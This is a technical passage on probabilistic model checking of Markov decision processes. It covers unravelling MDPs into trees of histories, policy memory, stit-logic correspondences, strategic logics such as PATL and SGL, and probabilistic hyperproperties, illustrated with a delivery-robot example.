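A PCTL model checker works through a formula from the inside out. It finds the states that satisfy each innermost part, labels them, and treats the label as a new atomic proposition in the next part. Each operator needs one graph search and one set of equations, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the complexity as linear in the size of the formula and polynomial in the size of the MDP. A step bound of $k$ adds a factor because it takes $k$ sweeps. Checking full LTL takes time polynomial in the model but doubly exponential in the formula.

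An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP can still be slow, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of things the model describes. El Mqirmi and colleagues' flag-collecting task has about 15,000 states with one agent and about 820 million with three.

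## What is proved by unravelling a model into histories

The algorithms above mostly return memoryless policies, but an agent can in general use everything that has happened so far. Logics of agency describe agents in tree-shaped models, where every point has a single past. An MDP is not a tree, because different runs can pass through the same state. Its unravelling is the tree-shaped model whose states are the histories of the MDP. The two models give the same probabilities and expected rewards, and every policy of the MDP, however much memory it needs, is memoryless in the tree. The proof is short, but it depends on what a history contains, and at least one published correspondence is wrong on this point.

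### The tree of histories

Take an MDP with initial state $s_0$. A history $h=s_0a_0s_1\dots s_n$ contains the actions as well as the states, every action in it is available where the agent takes it, and every move has positive probability. Write $\mathrm{last}(h)$ for $s_n$. The unravelling is an MDP with the following parts:

- Its states are the histories that begin in $s_0$, and its initial state is the history that consists of $s_0$ alone.
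- The actions available in $h$ are those available in $\mathrm{last}(h)$.
- Taking action $a$ in $h$ leads to the longer history $h\,a\,s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid\mathrm{last}(h),a)$.
- The labels and rewards of $h$ are those of $\mathrm{last}(h)$, and each action or step earns what it earns in the MDP.

Every history except the initial one has exactly one predecessor, obtained by deleting its last action and state, so the unravelled model is a tree. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (2020) defines the same tree cut off after $H$ steps, with one layer of histories for each length up to $H$.

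In the delivery robot's model, let the states "done" and "hurt" each have a single action, "stay", that leads back to the same state. The initial history "start" has four successors: "start fast done", "start fast hurt", "start slow done" and "start slow start". The robot has a new choice only after the last of these, and the other three continue without branching. The tree therefore has $3n+1$ histories with $n$ steps, which is unusually few.

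### Why the two models agree

The argument matches paths first, then policies, then probabilities, and finally labels and rewards. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (2019) uses a similar argument for a related construction, with a bijection between histories, a bijection between policies, and an induction on probabilities.

Let $\omega=s_0a_0s_1a_1\dots$ be a path of the MDP, let $h_n$ be its prefix with $n$ steps, and define $U(\omega)=h_0a_0h_1a_1\dots$. This is a path of the tree, because each $h_{n+1}$ extends $h_n$ by a possible move. Two different paths have different prefixes from the first position where they differ, so $U$ is injective. Each move in the tree appends exactly one action and one state, so each history on a tree path is a prefix of all the later ones. The last states of these histories, with the actions between them, form a path of the MDP that $U$ maps to the tree path.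 $U$ is therefore also surjective, and hence a bijection.

A policy of the MDP assigns to each history $h$ a distribution over the actions available in $\mathrm{last}(h)$. A memoryless policy of the tree assigns such a distribution to each state of the tree. The states of the tree are the histories, and the actions available in $h$ are those available in $\mathrm{last}(h)$, so the two kinds of policy are the same functions. History-dependent policies of the tree are no more general than memoryless ones, because the current state of the tree already determines how the run reached it.

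Now fix a policy $\pi$ and use it in both models. The initial history has probability 1 in each. If the two models agree on $h$, they also agree on every extension of it, because in both of them

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(h\,a\,s')=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(h)\cdot\pi(a\mid h)\cdot P(s'\mid\mathrm{last}(h),a).$$

By induction, matched finite prefixes have equal probability, and so do the cylinder sets of paths that begin with them. Any two cylinder sets are either disjoint or nested, so the family of cylinder sets, together with the empty set, is closed under intersection. By a standard uniqueness theorem, two probability measures that agree on such a family also agree on every event that can be built from it using complements and countable unions. These events include every one that a PCTL or LTL path formula can express.

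The argument assumes that a measure on infinite paths exists. This follows from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which turns a rule for extending each finite history by one random step into a probability measure on infinite sequences. Marion's *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof in the proof assistant Lean. Hölzl had earlier formalised the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses his version to build the path measure of an MDP under a history-dependent policy, where each step samples the next state and then the agent's next action.

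*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) points out that Lean's version conditions each step on the whole history and lets the set of possible values change from step to step. It therefore covers history-dependent policies without the need to build a tree. The same paper proves one of its theorems over finite lists of actions and observations without measure theory, and needs the measure on infinite runs only for a statement about convergence. Similarly, the proof above uses only multiplication to match finite histories, and needs the measure only for events such as "the robot never reaches hurt".

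The $n$th state of $U(\omega)$ is $h_n$, whose last state is $s_n$, so matched paths have the same labels and rewards at every step. A path formula therefore holds on one path exactly when it holds on the other, and a reward total has the same distribution in both models, and so the same expected value.

The unravelling also preserves the truth of nested formulas. If we delete the common beginning from the histories below a history $h$, that part of the tree is the unravelling from $\mathrm{last}(h)$. By induction on the formula, $h$ satisfies a PCTL formula in the tree exactly when $\mathrm{last}(h)$ satisfies it in the MDP. This holds because each $\mathrm{P}$ ranges over all policies anew. If one history-dependent policy stays fixed for the whole formula, two histories with the same last state can satisfy different formulas. Under "slow once, then fast", $\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$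 holds at the outset but not after a slow step has left the robot at "start", because its chance of success is then 0.9. Ohlmann and colleagues keep a single policy fixed, so they evaluate formulas at histories rather than states.

### One policy, worked through the tree

In the tree, "slow once, then fast" is the memoryless policy that picks slow in "start" and fast in "start slow start". The robot then has only three possible runs, leaving out the "stay" steps at the end:

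| Run | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| start, slow, done | 0.50 | 4 |
| start, slow, start, fast, done | 0.45 | 3 |
| start, slow, start, fast, hurt | 0.05 | −2 |

The two successful runs have a combined probability of 0.95, and weighting the rewards by the probabilities gives 3.25, the same values as before.

An engineer who wants a memoryless policy for the original MDP has to merge the tree's choices at "start" into one. Copying the first choice gives the always-slow policy, whose expected reward is only 3. It is better to count how often the robot takes each action. Under "slow once, then fast", it acts slow exactly once and fast 0.5 times on average, a ratio of two to one. The memoryless policy that picks slow with probability 2/3 reproduces these averages, so it has the same success probability and expected reward.

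This works in any finite MDP whose runs end after a finite expected number of steps. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes $a$ in $s$ before the run ends, and let $N(s)=\sum_a x(s,a)$. Every visit to $s$ is either the start of the run or an arrival from somewhere else, so

$$N(s)=[s=s_0]+\sum_{s',a}x(s',a)\,P(s\mid s',a),$$

where the bracket is 1 if $s$ is the initial state and 0 otherwise. Define a memoryless policy by $\sigma(a\mid s)=x(s,a)/N(s)$ wherever $N(s)>0$. Substituting $x(s',a)=N(s')\,\sigma(a\mid s')$ turns the equation into the one for the expected visits under $\sigma$, so both policies have the same visits. Expected total reward is $\sum r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$, and the probability of ending in a given final state is also a linear function of the visits, so these agree too. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing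 MDPs* (2018) credits the general theorem, which also covers infinite state spaces, to Feinberg and Rothblum. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses the finite version to turn visit counts, which satisfy linear constraints, into memoryless policies.

Equal visits do not mean equal runs, however:

| Policy | "done" within 1 step | "done" within 2 steps | "done" eventually | Expected reward |
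|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow once, then fast | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 3.25 |
| slow with probability 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.844 | 0.950 | 3.25 |
| always slow | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 3.00 |

Runs under the history-dependent policy never take more than two steps, but one in nine under the 2/3 policy takes longer. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) shows this effect in a one-state model, where one action loops and the other ends the run. A policy that loops $n$ times and then stops always produces runs of length $n+1$. Its memoryless counterpart has the same expected visits, but its run lengths follow a geometric distribution. The counterpart also depends on the discount factor. If the robot discounts by 0.9 per step, its possible fast action on the second step counts for $0.9\cdot0.5=0.45$, and the memoryless policy's probability of choosing slow rises from 2/3 to about 0.69.

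Memoryless policies can be enough even when there are several goals. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) restates an earlier result that, when every target ends the run, some memoryless policy, possibly randomised, meets a list of reachability bounds whenever any policy does. Memoryless policies are not enough in general when there are deadlines, as the table shows, or requirements about the order of events. The unravelling works in all these cases because it preserves the probability of every history.

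### Histories without actions

Many definitions write a history as a sequence of states, without the actions. The histories "start fast done" and "start slow done" then both become "start done", so the map from paths to sequences of prefixes is no longer one-to-one.

For one policy and a requirement about states, this does no harm. Ohlmann and colleagues define the induced chain on state sequences and give each move the average of its probabilities over the agent's possible actions:

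$$P_\pi(s'\mid\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\rho)\,P(s'\mid\mathrm{last}(\rho),a).$$

Under the 2/3 policy, the move from "start" to "done" has probability $\tfrac13\cdot0.9+\tfrac23\cdot0.5=0.633$, which is correct. The chain also preserves expected costs, because it can assign each step its average cost.

Unravelling a model into state sequences does not preserve the distribution of costs. Suppose that acting fast uses three units of battery and acting slow uses one. The 0.633 probability of delivering in one step is the sum of 0.3 for a fast step and 0.333 for a slow one, so the probability of delivering in one step on one unit of battery is 0.333. That figure cannot be recovered from the state sequence "start done", which omits the action. A policy that depends on which action the agent randomly picked earlier also cannot be defined on state sequences alone. Roy and colleagues avoid this loss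 by defining policies on sequences of both states and actions. An engineer can also store the last action in the state, as the PRISM developers' advice about action probabilities suggests.

### Expected value is not a sum over paths

Stit logic describes agency in a tree of "moments", where an agent's action at a moment rules out some of the paths through that moment. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) connects such trees with MDPs so that a model checker can test which obligations a reward-optimal agent has. The correspondence depends on the unravelling, but two of the paper's definitions do not follow it.

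One concerns expected value. They define the probability of a path as the infinite product of the probabilities of its moves. Where no later choice matters, they define the quality of an action as the sum, over the paths it leaves open, of each path's value times its probability. This works in their example, a small tree with five paths. One action leads to values of 10 and 5 with equal probability, so its quality is 7.5. The other leads to a choice between a certain 7 and a gamble worth $0.7\cdot8+0.3\cdot4=6.8$, so its quality is 7.

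The sum works there because the moves stop being random after finitely many steps. It would also work for the original robot, because its runs become constant with probability 1. Suppose instead that the robot begins a new delivery after every outcome and always acts fast. On the most likely path, every delivery succeeds. The first $n$ deliveries succeed with probability $0.9^n$, which tends to 0, so this path has probability 0, and so does every other path. A sum over paths would therefore give the robot a value of 0. Each delivery earns 3.5 on average, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the true value is $3.5/(1-0.9)=35$.

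The expected value is an integral with respect to the path measure, and finite sums can approximate it. The $n$th sum adds up the probability of each $n$-step history times the discounted reward along it. If no reward exceeds $R$ in size, this sum is within $\gamma^nR/(1-\gamma)$ of the expected value. For the robot with endless deliveries, the sums are 3.5, 6.65, 9.485 and so on, converging to 35.

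Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also derive the usual recursive equation, which adds the reward of each step and the discounted quality of the best next action. Their algorithm finds optimal actions by value iteration on the MDP, so the faulty sum does not enter the computation. Their sequel, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), omits the sum and defines quality by a recursion without rewards:

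$$Q(K)=\sum_{m'}\Pr(m'\mid m)\,\max_{K'}Q(K').$$

Here $K$ is an action at moment $m$, $m'$ ranges over the moments that may follow, and $K'$ ranges over the actions available there. In a tree without ends, every constant satisfies this equation, so the equation alone does not define quality. The discounted equation with rewards does define it, if both the rewards and the solution are bounded.

### When a node is a state and a time

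The other departure changes the shape of the model. In their 2022 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas identify a moment with a pair $\langle s,t\rangle$ of a state and a time, and order moments by time. A stit model has to be a tree. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) and *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) both express this as a condition on the past: if two different moments precede a third, one precedes the other.

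The robot's model violates this condition after two steps. The robot can deliver on the first step and stay at "done", or go slow, remain at "start" and deliver on the second. Both runs reach $\langle\text{done},2\rangle$, one through $\langle\text{done},1\rangle$ and the other through $\langle\text{start},1\rangle$. Neither of these earlier nodes precedes the other, since they have the same time, so $\langle\text{done},2\rangle$ has two pasts and the model is not a tree.

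Ordering by time alone also allows runs that cannot happen. A path in stit logic is a maximal set of mutually comparable moments, so under this ordering any choice of one state for each time is a path. This includes "done" at time 1 followed by "start" at time 2, although the robot never leaves "done".

The actions do not fit stit logic either. It requires the actions available at a moment to divide the paths through that moment into disjoint sets, so each path belongs to exactly one action. If a path is a set of state-time pairs, the fast and slow deliveries are the same path, $\langle\text{start},0\rangle,\langle\text{done},1\rangle,\langle\text{done},2\rangle$ and so on, and it belongs to both actions. The probability of moving from $\langle\text{start},0\rangle$ to $\langle\text{done},1\rangle$ then has no single value, because it is 0.9 for one action and 0.5 for the other. Elsewhere,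 the paper defines a path as a sequence of transitions that include the actions. That would separate the two deliveries, but it does not match the paper's account of a path as a set of moments.

A policy defined on state-time pairs also has too little information for some tasks. Suppose a robot is randomly sent through the kitchen, where it picks up coffee, or the mail room, each with probability 0.5. Both routes lead to the same corridor at step 2. The robot should then go to the office if it has coffee and to the charging dock otherwise. A history-dependent policy can always succeed. A policy on state-time pairs must treat both arrivals at $\langle\text{corridor},2\rangle$ alike, so if it picks the office with probability $q$, it succeeds with probability $0.5q+0.5(1-q)=0.5$ for any $q$.

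Policies of this kind are called Markov or step-counter strategies, and *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) notes that they do not include all finite-memory policies. Adding a fixed amount of memory to the step counter may still not be enough when the model is infinite. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (2022) constructs an MDP with countably many states, each of which already determines the time. The objective is for the running average payoff to be nonnegative in the limit. Some policies achieve this with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but every finite-memory policy achieves it with probability 0.

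The unravelling fixes all of these faults. Each history has one past, impossible runs never appear, and the next action splits the paths through a history into disjoint sets. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a similar construction in their 2024 paper, which assigns a moment to each visit of each state in a "roll-out" of the MDP and lets a policy map moments to actions. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) unrolls the MDP into a tree with finite branching and renames the actions at each moment, so that "fast" at the outset and "fast" after a failed slow step are different actions. Both descriptions are informal, but they amount to the unravelling if two visits count as different whenever anything earlier differed, including the action that led there.

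The tree also clarifies what it means to fix an agent's first action, as the 2022 algorithm does before calling the model checker. If the robot must act slow in the initial history but can choose any action afterwards, its lowest probability of "done" is $0.5+0.5\cdot0.9=0.95$. If the engineer deletes "fast" from the state "start", the robot must act slow on every visit to "start", and the lowest probability becomes 1. Adding a separate copy of "start" for the first visit, and deleting "fast" only from that copy, gives the correct answer without building the tree.

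### Working without the whole tree

When possible, it is better to work with state-time pairs than to build the tree of histories, because there are usually far fewer pairs. The test world in the 2022 paper is a small grid with 14 states, where the agent has four actions and each can move it in four directions. That gives up to 16 action-outcome pairs per step. If all of them remain open, there are $16^{10}$, or about 1.1 trillion, histories after ten steps. The same ten steps involve at most $14\cdot11=154$ state-time pairs.

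State-time pairs, which are the states of the MDP with a step counter added, do not form a tree, but they are a sound model for many computations, such as those for a single reward total or a single target with a deadline. The formal proofs in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* use a related fact to restrict the search for optimal policies to those that depend only on the state and time. If a requirement has a deadline of $k$ steps but depends on more of the past than the state and time, the tree cut off at depth $k$ still gives the exact answer. Without a deadline, cutting the tree at depth $k$ leaves some runs undecided, and the error is at most their total probability, which is $1/2^k$ for the always-slow robot.

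Finite memory is more flexible. Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*, describe a policy by a set of modes, a starting mode for each state, a rule $\mathrm{mode}(q,s)$ for the next mode, and a probability $\mathrm{act}(q,s,a)$ for each action. The induced chain has pairs of a state and a mode as its states, with

$$P\big((s,q),(s',q')\big)=\sum_a\mathrm{act}(q,s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\quad\text{if } q'=\mathrm{mode}(q,s),$$

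and probability 0 otherwise. "Slow once, then fast" needs two modes, "first" and "later". Only four pairs are reachable, and they replace the infinite tree because any two histories that end in the same pair have the same future. The mode rule depends on the state and not on the action, so an agent that must recall its own random choices needs a rule that also depends on the action.

The number of modes can range from one to infinity. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) observes of a similar definition that a single memory state gives the history-independent policies, and one memory state for every history gives all history-dependent ones. Other policies fall between these extremes, such as one from *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (2017) whose memory holds the last ten states. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov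 Decision Processes* shows that in a finite MDP, a finite number of modes is enough for any achievable combination of probability bounds on LTL properties, although the number depends on the model and the query. Logics that quantify over policies are harder to check. Gerlach and colleagues prove that checking theirs is undecidable with unbounded memory but decidable with bounded memory.

### The product with an automaton

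An LTL formula determines what an agent has to remember. A deterministic automaton reads the labels of a run one at a time and has exactly one next state for each label. In the coffee task, it has to record whether the run has passed through the kitchen and whether the robot has ended up in the right place.

The product of an MDP with such an automaton has pairs $(s,q)$ as its states. Action $a$ moves it from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ if the automaton goes from $q$ to $q'$ when it reads the labels of $s'$, and with probability 0 otherwise. The corridor splits into two states, one with coffee and one without, so a memoryless policy of the product can succeed with probability 1.

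Paths of the product also correspond one-to-one with paths of the MDP. The labels along an MDP path determine the automaton's states, and deleting those states from the product path recovers the original. Each step has the same probability in both models, so the induction used for the tree applies again. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020) uses this correspondence for LTL on finite traces, where satisfying a formula means reaching an accepting automaton state. The problem becomes maximum reachability, and the resulting policy is memoryless on the product but history-dependent on the MDP. The policy needs at most one mode for each automaton state, as *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) notes.

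Checking LTL has doubly exponential complexity because of the step that builds the automaton. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* reports that for finite traces, specialised tools produce the smallest possible deterministic automaton and use less time and memory than an approach that uses automata for infinite runs, which existing tools cannot minimise effectively.

Properties of infinite runs, such as "from some point on, the robot is always safe", usually require a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula can be translated into one, but it may be nondeterministic, with several possible next states for the same label. One path of the MDP can then match several paths of the product. According to *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025), choosing among them can require knowledge of the future,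 which neither the agent nor the environment has.

For example, suppose an automaton must guess the result of a coin toss in advance and accepts if the guess is right. Every sequence of tosses has an accepting run, so the property has probability 1. If the agent makes the guess in the product, it is right half the time, so a model checker would report 0.5.

An automaton is good for MDPs if the agent can make its nondeterministic choices without lowering the best achievable probability. In practice, researchers often use limit-deterministic automata, which confine these choices to a jump into a deterministic part. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) represents the jump as an extra action that changes the automaton state with probability 1 and leaves the MDP state unchanged. The same MDP path then corresponds to different product paths,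 depending on when the agent jumps, so the path bijection no longer holds. The optimal values still agree. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) states that a memoryless policy that maximises the probability of acceptance on the product induces a finite-memory policy that maximises the probability of the formula on the MDP.

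## Logics that quantify over policies, and which can be decided

PCTL has no symbol for a policy, but on an MDP every probability bound implicitly quantifies over all policies, and a bound nested inside another does so again, independently of the outer one. A deployed agent follows one policy for the whole run, so a nested formula can be true even though no single policy behaves as the formula seems to describe.

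Suppose the delivery robot can also wait at "start", and consider

$$\neg\mathrm{P}_{<1}[\mathrm{G}(\text{start}\wedge\neg\mathrm{P}_{<1}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}])].$$

Each "$\neg\mathrm{P}_{<1}$" means "some policy achieves probability 1". The formula is true of the robot because always waiting keeps it at "start" forever, and at every moment a different policy, which always chooses slow, would deliver with probability 1. If one policy had to satisfy both parts, its induced Markov chain would have to satisfy $\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\mathrm{G}(\text{start}\wedge\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}])]$. No policy can do this, because a robot that stays at "start" forever never delivers.

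The two readings can differ even without nesting. Every policy satisfies "$\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$ or $\mathrm{P}_{<0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$", because each policy has a single success probability. Under the standard semantics, the robot satisfies neither part, so the formula is false.

*Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2022) uses "model checking" for the problem in which each probability bound can have its own policy, and "synthesis" for the problem of finding one policy that satisfies the whole formula. Model checking PCTL takes polynomial time in the size of the MDP. Synthesis is much harder, and its difficulty depends on which policies are allowed.

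### One policy for a whole PCTL formula

The table gives the results that Bordais and colleagues prove or collect. Their logic extends PCTL with linear comparisons, such as "success is at least twice as likely as failure".

| Formulas | Memoryless, deterministic | Memoryless, randomised | History-dependent, deterministic | History-dependent, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every operator has a step limit | NP-complete | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | in EXPSPACE |
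| a step-limited formula must hold at every moment | NP-complete | in PSPACE | in 2EXPTIME | undecidable |
| no restriction | NP-complete | in EXPTIME | undecidable | undecidable |

The first column is the easiest to explain because a memoryless deterministic policy is a list with one action per state. An algorithm can guess the list and check the induced Markov chain in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. For memoryless randomised policies, the unknowns are real numbers. Ohlmann and colleagues report a PSPACE bound for full PCTL in this case. However, Bordais and colleagues traced an earlier claim of this kind to its source and found a proof of only the weaker EXPTIME bound.

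With unlimited memory, full PCTL synthesis is "highly undecidable", meaning harder than the halting problem. Bordais and colleagues prove undecidability for the middle row by a reduction from two-counter machines, which are programs that store only two whole numbers and can increase, decrease and test them for zero. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it halts. One way to store a number $n$ in a policy is to give some event the probability $1/2^n$. A formula that must hold at every moment can then force this probability to halve whenever the program adds one to $n$. If only a policy that simulates the program correctly satisfies the formula, an algorithm for synthesis would also solve the halting problem.

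Deterministic policies avoid this in the middle row because only finitely many of them differ over a fixed number of steps, whereas randomised policies have a continuum of choices at each step. Bordais and colleagues characterise the set of policies that satisfy the formula at every moment as a fixed point, which an algorithm can compute when the policies are deterministic. When the bounds are restricted to 0 and 1, synthesis is EXPTIME-complete for deterministic policies with memory.

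Published accounts disagree about whether PCTL synthesis with history-dependent policies is known to be undecidable. Ohlmann and colleagues call it undecidable in their introduction, but their summary table lists it as unknown for randomised policies, and they say the undecidability proofs are for slightly richer logics. Bordais and colleagues say the problem is undecidable for PCTL itself, with both deterministic and randomised policies. Gerlach and colleagues also rely on undecidability for PCTL, citing a 2006 paper by Brázdil, Brožek, Forejt and Kučera.

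Ohlmann and colleagues look for a useful fragment of PCTL that an algorithm can handle without restricting the policies. Their Continuing PCTL drops disjunction and "next", and its only temporal operator is a form of weak until, "$\phi_1$ holds until $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ hold together, or forever". An example is "with probability at least 0.9, the robot stays safe, at least until it reaches a point from which it stays safe forever with probability 0.99". They turn the nested condition into linear inequalities on single transitions of a larger MDP and solve them with a version of value iteration. The method finds a policy whenever some policy would still satisfy the formula if every bound were slightly higher.

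### Coalitions and opponents

PCTL treats all unresolved choices alike. In a stochastic game, several agents make these choices, and a designer controls only some of them. Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL) therefore names a coalition $C$ before each probability bound. The formula $\langle\!\langle C\rangle\!\rangle\mathrm{P}_{\ge p}[\psi]$ means that the members of $C$ have policies that make $\psi$ hold with probability at least $p$, whatever policies the other agents follow. On an MDP, which has one agent, $\langle\!\langle1\rangle\!\rangle$ means "for some policy", and the empty coalition means "for every policy", as in PCTL.

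Suppose that before each of the robot's attempts, a person decides whether the aisle is clear or crowded. In a clear aisle, everything works as before. In a crowded aisle, the fast action succeeds with probability only 0.7 and otherwise harms someone, while the slow action works as before. Can the robot guarantee "done" within two attempts with probability at least 0.9?

For games in which agents take turns, *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) describes the algorithm, which takes the maximum at states where the coalition chooses and the minimum elsewhere. On the last attempt, the robot's best choice is to act fast and the person makes the aisle crowded, so the value is 0.7. On the first attempt, the value is $\max(0.9,\;0.5+0.5\cdot0.7)=0.9$ if the aisle is clear and $\max(0.7,\;0.85)=0.85$ if it is crowded. The person again chooses crowded,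 so the robot can guarantee 0.85 but not 0.9. If the person joins the coalition, the two can achieve 0.95.

The logic rPATL adds expected rewards. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) describes its two kinds of objective. A P operator bounds the probability of an event, and an R operator bounds the expected value of a reward measure. If each attempt counts as one unit, $\langle\!\langle\text{robot}\rangle\!\rangle\mathrm{R}_{\le2}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]$ means that the robot can deliver within two attempts on average, whatever the person does. The formula is true because always acting slow takes two attempts on average in any aisle. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) points out that checking rPATL essentially reduces to solving two-player games between the coalition and everyone else. The model checker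 PRISM-games implements the algorithms for checking rPATL.

When agents choose at the same time, the best guarantee may be a limit that no policy attains. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) gives a game in which a player can force a goal with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1. The same happens when a robot and a person meet at a doorway and simultaneously choose whether to wait or cross. If both wait, they try again; if both cross, they collide; if only one crosses, the robot gets through safely, either at once or after the person. A robot that crosses with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round gets through with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the person does. But no policy guarantees success with probability 1. If the robot ever crosses with positive probability, a person who crosses in that round may collide with it, and if the robot never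 crosses, a person who always waits keeps it there forever. So $\langle\!\langle\text{robot}\rangle\!\rangle\mathrm{P}_{\ge p}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{through}]$ is true for every $p<1$ and false for $p=1$.

Treating everyone outside the coalition as an adversary is often too pessimistic, since a person in a doorway has their own goals. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) extends rPATL to Nash equilibria, in which no side can do better by changing its policy alone. In the formula $\langle\!\langle C:\overline{C}\rangle\!\rangle_{\max\ge x}(\mathrm{P}[\psi_1]+\mathrm{P}[\psi_2])$, the coalition's goal is $\psi_1$ and the others' goal is $\psi_2$. The formula holds if the two probabilities add up to at least $x$ in the equilibrium with the highest sum. The definition accepts approximate equilibria, in which neither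 side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone.

Another way to keep checking tractable is to bound probabilities one step at a time. In *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) define PAMC, a logic that can express "at every step, the coalition can stay in the safe region for the next step with probability at least 0.9", which PATL cannot. Checking PAMC takes time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential only in how deeply the formula alternates two kinds of recursion. An algorithm can also determine whether a PAMC formula has any model, which helps to find contradictory specifications. But a bound on each step is a weak guarantee for a long run, because small risks accumulate.

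### Keeping a policy fixed

PATL, like PCTL, starts afresh at every bound. On the original robot, $\langle\!\langle\text{robot}\rangle\!\rangle\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]\wedge\langle\!\langle\text{robot}\rangle\!\rangle\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.8}[\mathrm{X}\,\text{done}]$ is true, because always-slow satisfies the first part and always-fast the second. Stochastic game logic (SGL) separates the choice of a policy from the probability bounds, so that one policy can serve several of them:

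$$\langle\!\langle\text{robot}\rangle\!\rangle\big(\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}]\wedge\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.8}[\mathrm{X}\,\text{done}]\big).$$

This formula is false. To deliver on the first step with probability 0.8, the robot must act fast with probability at least 0.75. It then harms someone with probability at least 0.075, so its chance of ever delivering is at most 0.925.

SGL handles memory in an unexpected way. When it evaluates a nested bound later in a run, it keeps the same policy but erases what the policy remembers. Gerlach and colleagues show the effect with a small example, which translates to the robot that can wait:

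$$\langle\!\langle\text{robot}\rangle\!\rangle\,\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\mathrm{X}(\text{start}\wedge\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.9}[\mathrm{X}\,\text{done}])].$$

The policy "wait once, then act fast" satisfies this formula in HyperSt², the logic that Gerlach and colleagues propose, because the policy continues from the history so far. In SGL, the policy starts again after the first step and waits once more, so it does not satisfy the formula. No other policy does either, so the formula is false in SGL. The difference disappears for memoryless policies, because their choices do not depend on the history.

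Strategy logic goes further and gives policies names, so that a formula can use the same policy in several places. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, describe it as treating strategies as first-order variables, and mention a probabilistic version by Aminof and colleagues. A formula in this style is

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;(\text{robot},x)(\text{person},y)\;\mathrm{P}_{\ge0.95}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}],$$

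which means that there is a policy $x$ such that, for every policy $y$, the robot delivers with probability at least 0.95 when it follows $x$ and the person follows $y$.

### Comparing several runs

Many requirements compare two probabilities without setting a value for either. For example, a delivery company might have to show that its robot is equally likely to harm people whether or not the customer paid for priority. This is a hyperproperty, a property that compares several runs or policies.

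*HyperPCTL* (2018) extends PCTL with quantifiers over the states in which different runs begin, but only for Markov chains. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, add quantifiers over policies. If the model has one initial state labelled "paid" and another labelled "free", the company's requirement becomes

$$\exists\sigma\,\forall s(\sigma)\,\forall s'(\sigma)\;\;(\text{paid}_s\wedge\text{free}_{s'})\Rightarrow\mathrm{P}(\mathrm{F}\,\text{hurt}_s)=\mathrm{P}(\mathrm{F}\,\text{hurt}_{s'}).$$

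There is a policy $\sigma$ under which a run starting in a "paid" state and a run starting in a "free" state have the same probability of harm. The subscripts show which run each label belongs to.

Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, introduce the logic PHL, which quantifies over both policies and individual paths. Its formulas can compare probabilities under different policies:

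$$\forall\sigma\,\forall\sigma'\;\;\mathrm{P}(\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}_\sigma)-\mathrm{P}(\mathrm{F}\,\text{done}_{\sigma'})\le0.1.$$

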